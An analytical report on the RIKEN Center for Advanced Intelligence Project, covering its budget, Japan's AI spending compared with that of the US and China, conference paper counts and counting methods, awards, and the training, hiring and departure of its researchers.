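# RIKEN AIP's impact and Japan's standing in global AI research

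## What RIKEN AIP is, and how Japan's AI spending compares with that of the US and China

The RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) is a machine learning research centre in Nihonbashi, Tokyo. It belongs to RIKEN, a large public institute for research across the natural sciences, and began as a ten-year project of Japan's science ministry, MEXT. The project ran from fiscal year (FY) 2016 to FY2025. Japanese fiscal years start in April, so it ended in March 2026. RIKEN AIP's *About AIP* gives 2016 as the launch, although the centre only opened in January 2017. Masashi Sugiyama directs the centre and leads one of its theory teams.

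MEXT wanted a single centre to bring together Japan's leading work in information science and put the results to use. Its advisory Information Committee argued for public funding in a 2020 review, which MEXT reprinted in *Programme Evaluation for the Information Field* (2023), because private companies can do only so much to develop long-term basic technology and train researchers. The centre had five aims: to develop basic technology for ten years ahead, strengthen sciences in which Japan was already strong, work on social problems such as natural disasters, deal with the ethical effects of AI, and train people.

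Three research groups divided up this work. The Generic Technology group, under Sugiyama, studied learning algorithms and the mathematics behind them. Naonori Ueda's Goal-Oriented Technology group applied machine learning to cancer, materials and earthquakes, among other things, and Koiti Hasida's AI in Society group took on ethics, law, privacy and the handling of personal data. (RIKEN replaced all three with new groups in April 2026.)

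Much of AIP is outside Tokyo, with sites at Tohoku, Nagoya, Kyoto, Osaka and Kyushu universities. It also has sites at several Tokyo institutions, including the University of Tokyo and the National Cancer Center. A professor typically keeps a university post, runs an AIP team part-time and brings students along. AIP employed 215 students this way in FY2018.

This arrangement makes the centre's size hard to state. In January 2020 the Information Committee counted 53 principal investigators (PIs, the heads of research teams) and 110 full-time researchers, and it also mentioned 34 part-time PIs. The 34 must be among the 53, because AIP had only 52 teams that year, according to *Ten Years of the RIKEN AIP Center and Its Future Direction* (Sugiyama, 2026). That leaves 19 full-time PIs. The committee did not say whether its 110 researchers included them, so AIP had between 110 and 129 full-time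 scientific staff. Some published totals are much larger, but they consist largely of visitors and students. *On the FY2026 Draft Budget and FY2025 Supplementary Budget* (MEXT, 2026) gives 683 people in 46 teams and units as of December 2025. For December 2023, *Results So Far and the Future of AIP* (Sugiyama, 2024) lists 137 full-time researchers, 284 visiting researchers and 96 students.

### The bet on theory and imperfect labels

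AIP's theory group chose to focus on proving why modern methods work and on learning from data too poor for the usual methods. AIP did not set out to build the largest models.

An ordinary image classifier learns from examples that each have one correct label. These labels are expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine. Weakly supervised learning aims to train classifiers with less informative labels. In partial-label learning, one form of this approach, each example has a short list of candidate labels, one of which is correct. Sugiyama gives the example of a handwritten digit labeled "1 or 7".

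One standard way to train on such a list is to let the model's own current opinion divide the credit. Write *S* for the candidate list and *p(y)* for the probability the model now gives to label *y*. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, becomes

Σ *w(y)* · loss(*y*), summed over the labels *y* in *S*, where *w(y)* = *p(y)* / (the sum of *p* over *S*).

Suppose the model gives the picture a probability of 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.1 of being a 7, with the rest spread over digits not on the list. The weights for 1 and 7 are then 0.75 and 0.25, so training pulls the model mostly towards "1", and the next round recomputes the weights. Early guesses are close to random, but the rest of the data corrects them. One picture of a 1 is labelled "1 or 7" and another "1 or 4", so only "1" appears consistently. The method therefore needs the wrong candidates to vary. If every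 1 and every 7 were labelled "1 or 7", no algorithm could tell the two digits apart.

Candidate lists are often easy to get, and Sugiyama suggests two uses for them. A caption that names three people provides a list for each face in the photograph without any human labelling, and a quick clinical test may narrow a diagnosis to a cold or influenza.

Sugiyama lists a result by Kim and Taiji Suzuki among the group's main achievements. It concerns the parity problem, which is to determine whether the number of ones in some part of a string of bits is odd or even. This is known to be hard to learn from examples. Kim and Suzuki proved that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn it if trained to write out its intermediate steps, with the time and data required growing only polynomially with the size of the problem.

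### AIP's budget

The centre's budget for its first six years totalled 17.0 billion yen, according to the *Interim Evaluation of the AIP Project* (2022) by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), the cabinet-level body that reviews large national research projects. MEXT's 2023 evaluation lists higher figures for four of those years.

| Fiscal year | CSTI (billion yen) | MEXT, January 2023 (billion yen) | Source of the difference |
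|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.450 | – | – |
| 2017 | 2.950 | – | – |
| 2018 | 3.051 | 3.521 | no breakdown |
| 2019 | 3.051 | 3.055 | Cabinet Office transfer |
| 2020 | 3.249 | 3.256 | Cabinet Office transfer |
| 2021 | 3.249 | 3.576 | supplementary budget of 0.320, plus a transfer |

CSTI's series counts only the initial budget, which the government sets at the start of the year, while MEXT's also includes money added later. The additions were small Cabinet Office transfers for research on drug targets and, in FY2021, money from a supplementary budget, the extra spending that Japanese governments usually approve during the year. MEXT's itemised accounts begin in FY2019, so they do not explain the gap of 0.47 billion yen in FY2018. Actual spending differs from both series because a worldwide chip shortage delayed purchases and AIP carried money from one year into the next. AIP spent 2.94 billion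 yen in FY2020 and 3.48 billion in FY2021.

The initial budget for FY2022 was again 3.249 billion yen. MEXT requested 3.801 billion for FY2023, but the budget had fallen to 2.8 billion by FY2025, and the draft for FY2026 was 2.7 billion. The last two figures include an estimated share of RIKEN's general operating grant, so they are not exactly comparable with those for earlier years. If the FY2023 and FY2024 budgets were each between 2.8 and 3.8 billion, the ten years cost roughly 29 to 31 billion yen in total.

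Budget figures for "AIP" are easy to misread because MEXT also uses the name for a wider project that includes grants to universities through another agency, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). That project had 11.2 billion yen in FY2025, and the centre received a quarter of it.

### The charge that Japan spends too little

The best-known comparison comes from the news agency Kyodo and was published in The Japan Times (2018) in February 2018. Kyodo added up the AI-related items in Japan's draft budget for FY2018 and got 77.04 billion yen, or 720 million dollars, compared with about 500 billion yen for the US government and 450 billion for the Chinese government. A few days later, an editorial in The Japan Times (2018) used the figures to argue that money would matter "a lot" in the AI race and that Japan had to step up its efforts.

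AIP's 3.05 billion yen was 4 per cent of Kyodo's total for Japan. Two other ministries accounted for more than three quarters of that total. The industry ministry had 39.3 billion yen for robot technology and AI chips, and the labour ministry had 19.6 billion for medical data and drug research. The total therefore covered government support for AI in a broad sense, including industrial policy, and is a poor measure of what Japan spent on research like AIP's.

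The foreign totals are even less certain. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) examined how much Chinese spending could fairly be compared with American spending. They worked at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the US government. They counted only central government spending on AI research and development that there was good reason to think China would actually pay out. A 15-billion-dollar fund for the AI industry in the city of Tianjin had alarmed American observers, but it did not appear to come from the central government, focus on research and development, or consist of money actually paid out.

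Colvin and colleagues examined four Chinese funding channels for 2018 and found 138 million dollars of non-defence AI research that was at least partly comparable. Kyodo's figure for China was about 4.2 billion dollars at the exchange rate of the time, or thirty times as much. But the 138 million is a minimum, because the two channels with good data handled only about a tenth of China's non-defence research spending. An earlier study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which applied looser rules to much the same channels, estimated 211 to 452 million dollars. Colvin and colleagues concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total.

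For the US they cite firmer official numbers of 654 million dollars for AI research outside defence in FY2020, plus 319 million for AI work classified under other headings. That is far below Kyodo's 500 billion yen (about 4.7 billion dollars), but Japan's total would also shrink under the same rules, since the American system counts robotics separately from AI. Without the industry and labour ministries, Japan's total is 18 billion yen, or about 170 million dollars. By this crude estimate, the US spent four to six times as much as Japan, close to the six to one ratio implied by Kyodo's totals. The criticism that Japan trails the US in AI spending therefore holds under a stricter definition. It may well be right about China too, but there isn't enough evidence from those years to show this.

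The gap in private investment was wider. Kyodo, citing Japanese government data, reported annual private investment of around 600 billion yen in Japan, about the same in China, and more than 7 trillion yen in the US. The difference between the American and Japanese figures was over eighty times the Japanese government's entire AI budget, so no plausible rise in public spending could have closed it. An industry ministry official told Kyodo that catching up in internet-related AI was almost impossible and that Japan would look for openings in manufacturing and health care. In the South China Morning Post's *Counter intelligence*, Mitsuru Ishizuka, an emeritus professor of AI at the University of Tokyo, gave Japan's small number of AI researchers as the first problem.

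### The recent rise, and who gets it

Japanese public spending on AI has since grown considerably. The Cabinet Office's *On AI-Related Budgets for FY2026* gives a total of 502.7 billion yen, up from 196.9 billion the year before. Of this, 387.3 billion is for a new industry ministry programme to build foundation models (large general-purpose models) for robots and other machines in the physical world. Supplementary budgets also rose, from 165.3 billion yen to 438.0 billion for FY2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI Measures in the Economic Package*.

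These totals are at least as mixed as Kyodo's. The Cabinet Office's FY2025 list included the AIP project, the running of the Fugaku supercomputer, research on the successor to 5G networks, and 10 billion yen for an unmanned aircraft to support combat. Ito and Nohara's *Japan to quadruple spending support for chips, AI in budget* reported an even larger figure, 1.23 trillion yen for the industry ministry in FY2026, but it combines AI with semiconductors. None of these totals can be compared with an American or Chinese one without the kind of sorting that Colvin and colleagues did. Within Japan, though, AIP's share clearly fell, from 4 per cent of Kyodo's total in FY2018 to about 0.5 per cent of the Cabinet Office's total in FY2026.

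The Cabinet Office's *Current State of AI Policy* (2026) includes a forecast that private AI-related capital investment in Japan, such as data centres, will triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. This category looks narrower than the one used for the 2018 figure of 600 billion yen, so the two figures do not show a trend. Even the 2029 figure is only about a sixth of what American companies invested in AI in 2018.

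The new funding closest to AIP's field is for AI for Science, a MEXT programme that received 37 billion yen in the FY2025 supplementary budget. The programme runs until FY2028, according to MEXT's evaluation of it (2026). Spread over three years, the money comes to about 12 billion yen a year, nearly four times AIP's FY2021 budget of 3.249 billion yen. The 37 billion yen total is also more than AIP cost in its first decade.

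None of it is earmarked for AIP. JST will give 32 billion yen to about fifteen large projects, roughly 2 billion each, and the other 5 billion to about a thousand grants of some 5 million yen each. AIP's researchers can presumably apply like anyone else. The programme pays for the use of AI in fields such as drug discovery and materials, whereas AIP's theory group studies AI itself. Some officials seem to have noticed this gap. A MEXT discussion draft, *On Promoting Science for AI and Science of AI* (2026), argues that Japan must be able to understand AI and lead research on it as well as use it. RIKEN has also had separate money for building foundation models for science. MEXT's *Strengthening AI Development Capability* (2025) lists 2.5 billion yen for this in FY2025, almost as much as AIP received that year.

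A MEXT evaluation from August 2026 gives a still larger figure, 66.3 billion yen, for a project on research infrastructure (databases, shared computers and the systems that connect them). The cover sheet lists it under "budget amount", but inside, the ministry describes its planned request for FY2027, the project's first year, as still under adjustment. The figure is therefore a request, not money that Japan has granted.

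### Whether theory comes cheap

One reply to the spending criticism is that a centre for theory does not need as much money as large models require. Sugiyama made a similar argument in 2024, when he conceded that foundation models require large resources and proposed that Japan build on its theoretical work until it had technology nobody else could copy.

AIP's accounts fit this reply. Of the 3.48 billion yen it spent in FY2021, 8 per cent went on equipment and 44 per cent on staff, with most of the rest going on rent, services and outside software work. Training large models takes far more computing than a proof about parity. In its January 2026 budget paper, MEXT planned to pay up to 5 billion yen for each new set of roughly 500 GPUs, the chips used for this training. At that price, AIP's entire FY2025 budget would buy about 280 GPUs. The same supplementary budget gave the National Institute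 of Informatics, which builds open language models, 4.7 billion yen towards computing.

The reply is weaker for the rest of AIP's work. Its earthquake researchers trained their models on simulations from RIKEN's K supercomputer, which was funded from other budgets, so the centre's budget understates what its results cost. Theoretical work also increasingly involves large models. Sugiyama's plans from 2026 include applying weakly supervised learning to the later training stages of foundation models and explaining how a model's performance scales with the computing it uses while answering. Researchers can hardly test such ideas without large models. For robots, Sugiyama writes that Japan must drastically strengthen its development of foundation models themselves, because the US and China are moving fast.

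Theoretical research costs little in computing, which explains how about 3 billion yen a year could support a serious research centre. Researchers were still expensive, and AIP had to compete with other employers for them as its own end date approached. Whether Japan can build its own large models is a separate question, and on that the critics of 2018 had a point, because AIP's budget was never big enough to build them.

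## What the conference paper counts show

Machine learning researchers publish their main results at annual conferences, and the leading ones accept about a quarter of submissions. NeurIPS and ICML are the two largest general conferences, and ICLR has similar standing. AIP has relied heavily on acceptances at these conferences as evidence of its progress, and the reviewers who evaluated AIP criticised it for this.

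In the table below, the counts from 2020 onwards come from Sugiyama's slides of May 2026. Those for 2019 come from MEXT's *Points Raised by the Information Committee in the AIP Interim Evaluation, and Responses* (2022).

| Year | NeurIPS | ICML | ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 21 | 14 | – |
| 2020 | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| 2021 | 17 | 26 | 9 |
| 2022 | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| 2023 | 35 | 23 | 7 |
| 2024 | 41 | 37 | 19 |
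| 2025 | 46 | 29 | 29 |
| 2026 | – | 35 or 43 | 34 |

Two counts of RIKEN AIP's ICML 2026 papers are dated 12 May. Sugiyama's slides for the Information Committee give 35, while RIKEN AIP (2026) announced 43 on its website that evening and listed them all. AIP has not explained the difference, but the slides probably used an earlier count because they had to be prepared before the meeting. The list contains 43 titles, so 43 is the better number.

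MEXT also lists four ICLR papers under 2019 and nine under 2020, while Sugiyama lists the same numbers under 2020 and 2021. ICLR chooses its papers in the winter before it meets, so MEXT probably sorted them by fiscal year. RIKEN AIP (2021) announced nine papers for ICLR 2021, which agrees with Sugiyama's dates. The NeurIPS figure for 2025 includes an artwork, and without it RIKEN AIP had 45 papers there (RIKEN AIP, 2025).

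### The comparison with 2015

Sugiyama's slides compare these counts with 2015, the year before the project began. That year, all of Japan had 8 papers at NeurIPS, 9 at ICML and 1 at ICLR, and gave almost none of the oral presentations that conferences reserve for their best papers. In 2025, AIP alone had 46 papers at NeurIPS, 29 at ICML and 29 at ICLR.

The ICML baseline is uncertain. In 2022 MEXT gave it as 3, citing a survey by the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a research institute under the ministry. The survey is Koshiba (2016), whose Japanese title describes it as an attempt based on "simple analysis" of conference proceedings. Sugiyama's slides from 2024 and 2026 gave 9 without a source. All three documents give 8 for NeurIPS, so they probably draw on the same survey, and somebody either miscopied the ICML number or corrected it. The later figure makes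 AIP's progress look smaller, which is some reason to trust it. AIP's 29 papers in 2025 were nearly ten times Japan's old total if the baseline was 3, and about three times if it was 9.

None of these documents explains how the survey assigned papers to countries. AIP counts any paper with at least one AIP author, but only 17 of its 29 papers at ICML 2025 had a first author who listed AIP as an affiliation. If the survey counted only first authors, 17 is the number to compare with the baseline.

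A larger problem is that the conferences themselves grew. NeurIPS accepted 403 papers in 2015, according to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2015 Venue Overview*, and 5,290 in 2025. Japan's share in 2015 was therefore

8 / 403 = 2.0 per cent.

To keep that share in 2025, Japan needed about 105 papers (5,290 × 0.02). AIP published 46, or 0.9 per cent of the conference's papers. Japanese universities and companies also published there without AIP, so the national total was higher, but AIP's figures don't show whether it reached 105. AIP alone published nearly six times as many NeurIPS papers as the whole country had ten years earlier, while the conference grew thirteenfold.

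### AIP's share of the conferences

AIP's share can be followed more closely from 2020, because its announcements usually include the conference totals. For NeurIPS 2023 and 2024, they give submissions and acceptance rates instead. RIKEN AIP (2023) reported 12,343 submissions and an acceptance rate of 26.1 per cent, which implies about 3,220 accepted papers. RIKEN AIP (2024) reported 15,671 submissions and a rate of 25.8 per cent, which implies about 4,040.

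| Conference | AIP papers | All accepted papers | AIP's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 21 | 1,900 | 1.1% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 35 | about 3,220 | 1.1% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 41 | about 4,040 | 1.0% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 46 | 5,290 | 0.9% |
| ICML 2020 | 18 | 1,088 | 1.7% |
| ICML 2024 | 37 | 2,609 | 1.4% |
| ICML 2025 | 29 | 3,260 | 0.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 43 | 6,352 | 0.7% |

AIP's NeurIPS papers more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, but the conference grew 2.8 times, so AIP's share of papers fell. Its share fell more steeply at ICML, which was almost six times as large in 2026 as in 2020. Counting 35 AIP papers at ICML 2026 instead of 43 would put its share below 0.6 per cent.

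AIP's budget did not grow in these years, and it had fewer teams in 2025 than in 2018, so publishing more papers is a respectable result. But its papers are a shrinking share of the field, and the slides' claim of a large increase since 2015 is true only of the raw number of papers.

### Who gets the credit for a paper

AIP uses full counting, which credits an institution with a whole paper if any of its members is an author. Fractional counting credits it with only its authors' share.

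*Proteo-R1*, one of AIP's papers at ICML 2026, is about designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. It has 29 authors, eleven of them at Stanford. Four list AIP, and all four also list a university in Tokyo. Full counting gives one paper each to AIP, Stanford and every other institution involved. Fractional counting gives AIP 4/29, or 0.14 of a paper. If the four authors' universities get half of their credit, AIP is left with 0.07. Another paper on the same list, about adapting models while they are in use, counts as one paper for AIP by every method because its only author, Tomoya Wakayama, lists only AIP.

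Applied to all 29 papers on the ICML 2025 list published by RIKEN AIP (2025), the methods give very different totals:

| Method | AIP's total at ICML 2025 |
|---|---|
| Any author lists AIP | 29 |
| First author lists AIP | 17 |
| Share of authors who list AIP | 15.6 |
| The same, splitting authors with several affiliations equally | 10.0 |

AIP's share of the conference was 0.3 per cent under the strictest method, a third of its share under full counting. Other institutions would also lose credit, so AIP's lower share is little guide to its rank. The counting rules also affected AIP's result at ICML in 2020. Sergei Ivanov, who ranked institutions there, credited AIP with 12 papers. RIKEN AIP reapplied his definition and found 16, which would have put it 31st in the world and first in Japan. Its own count, which includes every co-author, was 18.

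Fractional counting can also give AIP too little credit. Hyungi Lee and Wenlong Chen worked on a NeurIPS 2025 paper about helping models remember earlier data while they were interns at AIP, but they list only their universities. Three of the paper's seven authors list AIP, although five worked on it there.

Some authors have looser ties to AIP. RIKEN AIP (2023) marked one author at ICML 2023 as a "remote collaborator" and another as a doctoral student whom an AIP team leader helped supervise. Neither author added a paper to the list, because Emtiyaz Khan, who leads an AIP team, was an author of both papers. However, three of AIP's papers at NeurIPS 2025 qualified only because Ximing Li, of Jilin University in China, also listed AIP as an affiliation. No other author on any of the three listed a Japanese institution.

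### What the same people would have published anyway

In 15 of the 29 papers at ICML 2025, every author who listed AIP also listed a university, company or other institute. Many of these people had university posts and students of their own, so they would presumably have published some of this work without AIP. Taiji Suzuki, an author of eight of the 29, is a professor at the University of Tokyo, as is Sugiyama.

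The other 14 papers each had at least one author who listed only AIP. These papers are the most likely to have depended on the centre, though some of those authors would have written similar papers in jobs elsewhere. AIP may also have helped with the first 15 by paying for students, visitors and computing. A fair test would compare what its professors published before and after they joined with the output of similar professors who never joined. AIP's slides contain no such comparison. A reasonable guess is that the centre added about half of its full count, but the real figure could be much higher or lower.

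AIP came to depend less on its director, Sugiyama. He had 11 papers at ICML 2020, more than anyone else at the conference, when AIP's total was 18. In 2025 he was an author on three of the centre's 29 papers.

### Awards, talks and ratings

Prizes are better evidence of quality than acceptances, although there are few of them. Atsushi Nitanda and Suzuki won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2021 for work on very wide neural networks. They studied a common training method that makes many small corrections and averages the results, and proved that no other method could reduce the error faster as the data grows. According to AIP's slides, the award put the paper in the top 0.3 per cent of submissions. A year later Gang Niu, an AIP researcher, shared an honourable mention at ICLR for work on partial-label learning, the "1 or 7" problem described earlier. The 2022 conference had 3,391 submissions,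 of which 0.3 per cent is about ten papers.

Sugiyama gave a keynote at ICLR 2023, the first by a Japanese speaker according to his 2024 slides. He joined the ICML board in 2025. Khan held chair positions at ICLR 2024 and at AISTATS, a smaller conference on statistics and AI, in 2025 and 2026. Such positions show that other researchers trust a person's judgement, but they don't measure what AIP discovered.

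AIP's one oral presentation at ICML 2025, given to the top 1 per cent of submissions, came from Ichiro Takeuchi's team. It deals with a common error in data analysis. Suppose a researcher screens 100 unrelated measurements for a link with a disease, when in fact none has one, and keeps the strongest. An ordinary test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate will then find at least one "significant" link with probability

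1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

The test goes wrong because it doesn't account for the search. Takeuchi's team used selective inference, which compares the result only with data sets that would have led to the same choice, and extended it to a whole chain of analysis steps. AIP says the new test detects real effects much more often than earlier ones, and the team has released it as software.

Conferences mark some accepted papers as highly rated by making them orals or spotlights, and these labels give a broader test. NeurIPS 2020 gave them to 385 of its 1,900 papers, so 21 average papers would include about four. RIKEN AIP's 21 papers included nine, of which two were orals and seven were spotlights (RIKEN AIP, 2020).

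Its later results at the two largest conferences were weaker:

| Conference | AIP's orals and spotlights | Expected at the conference's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9 | 4.3 |
| ICML 2024 | 3 | 4.8 |
| ICML 2025 | 2 | 2.8 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4 | 6.5 |
| ICML 2026 | 2 | 3.6 |

Since 2024, AIP has had 11 orals and spotlights in the table, where an average institution would have had about 18. The gap of seven could be partly chance, and AIP did better elsewhere. Four of its 19 papers at ICLR 2024 were spotlights, and its three spotlights at NeurIPS 2024 were about the expected number. But Sugiyama's slides present orals and spotlights as having increased along with the papers, whereas AIP has not matched its 2020 result at NeurIPS or ICML. The ICML 2024 figures come from RIKEN AIP (2024).

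### Japan's place among countries

AIP was the leading Japanese institution at ICML 2020 but ranked only 31st. Japan as a whole was in a similar position at AAAI, a large American conference that covers all of AI. *Analysis of international conference trends*, a NISTEP study by Kamada, sorts the 1,589 papers from AAAI's 2020 meeting by the country of the first author's institution. China had 680 papers, or 43 per cent, and the US had 434. Japan had 37, or 2.3 per cent, and tied for seventh with Singapore. Several other rich, medium-sized countries were also far behind the leading two, with Britain, Australia, South Korea and Germany each having between 41 and 59 papers.

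Three years earlier, JST CRDS's *Report on the 31st AAAI Conference* had credited Japan with 24 papers and a 4 per cent share. Japan's number of papers then rose while its share fell to 2.3 per cent, the same pattern as AIP's at NeurIPS. The fall could be smaller than it looks, because the two reports may have counted differently.

Kamada also found that first authors with Japanese names mostly wrote with colleagues from their own organisation and seldom with people overseas. By contrast, 19 of AIP's 29 papers at ICML 2025 had a co-author at a foreign institution. This level of foreign collaboration may be a more distinctive achievement than the number of papers, although it is also one reason why full counting overstates AIP's contribution.

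### What the counts leave out

Much of AIP's applied work never appears at these conferences. Between FY2019 and FY2025, AIP published 17 papers in *Nature Communications*, mostly from its science and medical teams. AIP also helped develop software that checks ultrasound images of a fetus's heart. Japan's regulator approved the software, and Fujitsu began selling it in 2025. Shohei Shimizu's team released a program that infers causes from data without an experiment, and companies in the NEC and NTT groups built products on it.

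Paper counts are also a poor guide to who builds the strongest AI systems. JST's research strategy centre surveyed machine learning and related fields in FY2024 and found that China passed the US in share of papers in 2014 and in share of the most-cited 10% of papers in 2019. Eight of the ten institutions with the most papers were Chinese universities or institutes, and none was American. Yet the best-known machine learning systems came mainly from the US, and since 2015 mostly from companies. Companies can build such systems without publishing many papers, so a higher count at NeurIPS would not show that Japan was catching up with those companies.

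## Whom AIP trained, hired and lost

Training people was one of AIP's five aims. Most of its trainees were students and company employees who worked alongside its researchers. AIP also hired 321 full-time staff over ten years, and most of them have left. Japan's standing in AI depends partly on where these people went, but AIP has published only some of that information.

### Students, interns and company staff

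MEXT gave yearly figures for the project's first five years.

| Fiscal year | Part-time student researchers | Overseas interns | Company staff | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | 68 | 21 | 72 | 19 |
| 2018 | 215 | 57 | 147 | 40 |
| 2019 | 160 | 61 | 184 | 40 |
| 2020 | 126 | 1 | 128 | 39 |

A student who stayed for two years probably appears twice, so adding up the column would overstate the number of people.

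Many of the students' PIs were presumably already their university supervisors, so these students would have received much of this training without AIP. The centre added pay and contact with other teams.

Company employees brought a problem from their firm and worked on it with AIP's researchers. East Japan Railway, for example, had large amounts of data from devices that monitor its tracks, and from 2018 it worked with AIP to improve maintenance and train people in AI. The 184 people in FY2019 averaged between four and five per company, but MEXT's figures don't include how long anyone stayed. In FY2021, AIP began reclassifying some of its joint research with companies because it had decided the work was closer to technical advice. Between FY2020 and FY2022, the number of companies in joint research fell from 37 to 25, while the number of advisory arrangements rose from one to 15.

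The interns came from 27 countries and regions, according to the Cabinet Office, mostly through agreements between AIP and foreign universities. (The same set of papers also gives 54 instead of 57 for FY2018.) The pandemic then stopped almost all of these internships. AIP had hosted 142 interns by March 2021, and Sugiyama gave the total as 156 in December 2023, so only 14 had come in 33 months. Before the pandemic, AIP took that many in about three months. Closed borders explain much of the drop, but travel was back to normal by 2023 and intern numbers were still far below their earlier level.

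Some trainees had only loose ties to AIP. In June 2024 Takafumi Ojima and colleagues reported in *Nature Genetics* that predictions of type 2 diabetes from a person's genes became more accurate when they took body mass index into account. They then used machine learning to correct for genetic differences between populations, so that they could use the much larger European data sets to improve predictions for Japanese people. RIKEN AIP's *Annual Report FY2024* describes Ojima as a doctoral student at Osaka University, a visiting student at Tohoku University, and a trainee at both AIP and another RIKEN centre, so four institutions could count Ojima among their trainees.

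### Who left, and where they went

Most of AIP's own researchers had fixed-term contracts, with no promise of a permanent post. In his slides from May 2026, Sugiyama reported 224 departures of fixed-term staff by the end of the project.

| Fiscal year | Postdoctoral researchers | Research scientists | Technical staff | PIs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 18 |
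| 2019 | 23 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 32 |
| 2020 | 20 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| 2021 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 29 |
| 2022 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| 2023 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 2024 | 7 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| 2025 | 18 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 40 |
| All years | 114 | 53 | 47 | 10 | 224 |

Half of those who left were postdoctoral researchers, who hold temporary jobs meant for people who have recently finished a doctorate, so most would have left any employer within a few years. High turnover is also normal at RIKEN. In a statement defending fixed-term employment, RIKEN (2022) reported that an average of 170 researchers a year completed their terms and left between FY2019 and FY2021. AIP lost about 26 postdoctoral researchers, research scientists and PIs a year over the same period.

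The slides list some of the posts former staff took. In Japan, they became professors at Kyushu, Okayama and Nagasaki universities and associate professors at universities including Tokyo, Tohoku and Nagoya. Abroad, they became associate or assistant professors at the University of Queensland, Maastricht University, Télécom Paris, the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi and South Korea's Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology. The other three foreign universities on the list are Chinese: Shanghai Jiao Tong, Southeast and Southwest Jiaotong. According to the slides, many people also went to companies, none of which are named.

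These are good jobs, but AIP chose the examples. It has not published where all 224 went, or even how many got university posts. The list is also out of date. Sugiyama showed the same one in February 2024, and 70 more people left before the project ended.

### Team heads, and people with two jobs

The departure figures leave out much of the turnover among team heads. MEXT's chart of AIP's reorganisation in 2020 and 2021 names 52 people who led teams or units, including some whose teams were about to close. Of these, 27 are missing from AIP's chart for April 2026, but Sugiyama's figures include only nine PIs who left from FY2020 onwards. Most of the other 18 were probably professors who led their AIP teams part-time and so did not count as fixed-term staff, though some may have stayed at AIP in another role.

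AIP also brought in new leaders. The April 2026 chart lists 13 heads who were not on the earlier one, including Hitomi Yanaka. Yanaka won a ministry prize for young scientists in April 2024, while an associate professor at the University of Tokyo and a visiting scientist in AIP's natural language team. Yanaka now directs an AIP team that studies how to make AI systems explainable and reliable, according to RIKEN AIP's *Seeking a Postdoctoral Researcher (26-548)*.

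Naoto Yokoya, who leads AIP's geoinformatics team and was also an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, won the same prize that year. The team analyses satellite images, and its work includes a model that maps land cover around the world for disaster responders, even in regions with little training data. Researchers like Yanaka and Yokoya can take university jobs without leaving AIP, so AIP can keep much of a researcher's work even after losing them as a full-time employee.

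### Brain circulation or a drain

Sugiyama's slides present the departures as part of an international "brain circulation". On this view, a training centre is supposed to hire people young, give them a few years of good research, and send them on to jobs where they train others. The Information Committee took a similar view in March 2024, when it credited AIP with producing outstanding AI researchers who had gone on to universities and companies.

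In February 2024 Sugiyama also told the committee that good people were leaving because they had the project's end date in mind, and that AIP was finding it hard to recruit replacements. He was arguing for a successor to the project, so he had a reason to stress the damage. But the Information Committee's discussion paper from January had already warned that uncertainty about AIP's future was making it difficult to hire researchers and start new projects.

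The departure figures only partly support the claim that people were leaving. AIP lost 20 people in FY2023 and 21 in FY2024, fewer than in any of the previous four years. But those leaving had become more senior. Postdoctoral researchers made up 7 of the 21 departures in FY2024, compared with 23 of 32 in FY2019. Another 11 in FY2024 were research scientists, who are usually more experienced and harder to replace.

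There is stronger evidence for the hiring problem. In December 2023 AIP had 137 full-time researchers, and 154 staff had already left. It must therefore have hired at least

137 + 154 = 291

people by then. Since it hired 321 in the whole decade, at most 30 joined in the last 27 months of the project, or about 13 a year. The rate had been about twice as high in FY2020. AIP lost 28 people that year but had 164 full-time researchers at the end, by MEXT's count, the same as the year before, so it must have hired roughly as many as it lost. (MEXT's 164 seems to include more kinds of staff than the Information Committee's count of 110.) The calculation assumes that all these figures cover the same kinds of staff, and it would understate recent hiring if some of the 137 had transferred from elsewhere in RIKEN. Even so, 70 people left in those 27 months, more than twice the estimated number of new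 arrivals.

The 40 departures in FY2025, the most in any year, are harder to interpret. They included half of all the PIs on the list. By then the Information Committee had recommended that AIP continue after March 2026, so staff had less reason to fear that the centre would close. Many contracts may have ended with the project. RIKEN also replaced AIP's research groups in April 2026, and some teams did not continue. Sugiyama's figures do not separate resignations from expired contracts.

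They also don't show whether AIP helped the careers of those who left. Someone able enough to win a postdoctoral job at AIP might have become an associate professor anyway. AIP has published no comparison with similar researchers who worked elsewhere, just as it has published none for its papers. The word "circulation" also implies that some people return or keep working with their former colleagues. In August 2024, for instance, AIP held a joint workshop with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which had hired at least one former AIP researcher. But AIP does not report how many former staff came back or kept up their collaborations.

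### Japan's shortage of AI researchers

Losing a researcher matters more when there are few candidates to replace them. In March 2024 the Information Committee called the shortage of AI researchers serious and said that AIP needed to offer attractive pay and employment conditions. MEXT's *Basic Strategy for Promoting AI for Science* (2026) lists increasing the number of advanced AI researchers as one of six challenges for Japan. Neither the committee nor Sugiyama estimated the size of the shortage, so it is hard to tell how much of it AIP could have filled.

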